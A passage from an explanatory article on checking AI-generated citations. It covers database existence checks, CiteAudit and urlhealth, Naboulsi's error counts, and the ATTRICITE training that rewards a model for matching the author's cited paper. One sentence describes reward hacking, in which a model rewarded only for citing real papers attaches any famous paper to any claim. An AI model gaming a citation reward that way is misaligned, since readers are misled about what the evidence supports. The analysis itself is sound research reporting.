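### Checking that a reference exists

An existence check extracts the authors, title and year from a reference and compares them with records in databases such as Crossref or PubMed. If nothing matches, a person or a model with web search can look further. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* mentions CiteAudit, an open-source tool that checks citations automatically, as a possible countermeasure. It adds that CiteAudit has also shown how poorly commercial models catch their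 own reference errors.

Rao and colleagues built urlhealth, a tool for checking web links, and let models use it to correct their answers. The share of broken links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1% in three models, although by another count in the paper, 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were probably invented. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. The tool also could not classify 10–20% of links, often because websites block automated visitors.

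Anyone checking references has to decide how many errors a reference can contain and still count as real. This matters in cases like KPMG's, where most of the citations had wrong details. Naboulsi counted a real work with a wrong year or a misspelled author as real, but counted a real title with another paper's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

Database lookups can miss real works and confirm fabricated ones. In one sample of 50 references, they agreed with Naboulsi's own labels only 46% of the time, partly because they missed real works. In a later sample, 8 of the 20 references that the databases had confirmed were fabricated. A language model with web search then rechecked 6,852 confirmed references and rejected 26.8%. Without this correction, the 47.8-point difference would have been 33.5 points. The model was also wrong about roughly one in five of the references it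 judged fabricated, and only Naboulsi labeled references by hand. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

Even a perfect existence check would accept a real paper that does not support the claim, as with the legal citations to the wrong page. Naboulsi's checker was told not to judge support, so the study's rates leave out such citations. Rewarding a model only for citing real papers would let it earn the reward by attaching any famous paper to any claim.

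### Rewarding the human author's choice

A more demanding reward requires the model to find a particular paper. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) took passages from computer science papers, removed the citation from each, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the cited paper. The model can search Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and read what it finds, but has only five actions. It earns 1 point for choosing the cited paper and 0 for anything else. It can choose only from papers it has retrieved, so it cannot invent one.

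Training with GRPO on 350 passages raised accuracy from 49.4% to 59.8% on passages from the following year. Submitting the top result of a fixed search would have scored 35.5%. The larger Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0% without this training.

AttriCite's training rewards a citation only if it matches the author's choice, although several papers may support the same statement. Choi and colleagues had already used agreement with human authors to evaluate citations in CiteGuard, though CiteGuard also identifies valid alternatives.

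The model can also learn the citation mistakes in published papers. If it cited sources exactly as medical papers do, about 8% of its citations would be seriously wrong. The rate in computer science may differ. Choi and colleagues kept only passages whose cited paper turned up in a search based on the passage, which probably removed some citations to unrelated papers. A cited paper could still pass this filter if it was on the right topic but did not support the statement.

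They describe finding the author's source as one stage of a larger process, followed by checking whether the source supports the claim and searching for alternatives. The support check would catch many of the authors' individual errors, but not a biased choice among real papers. For example, a model trained to match the authors' citations in Greenberg's study of muscle disease would almost never have been rewarded for citing the contrary evidence.
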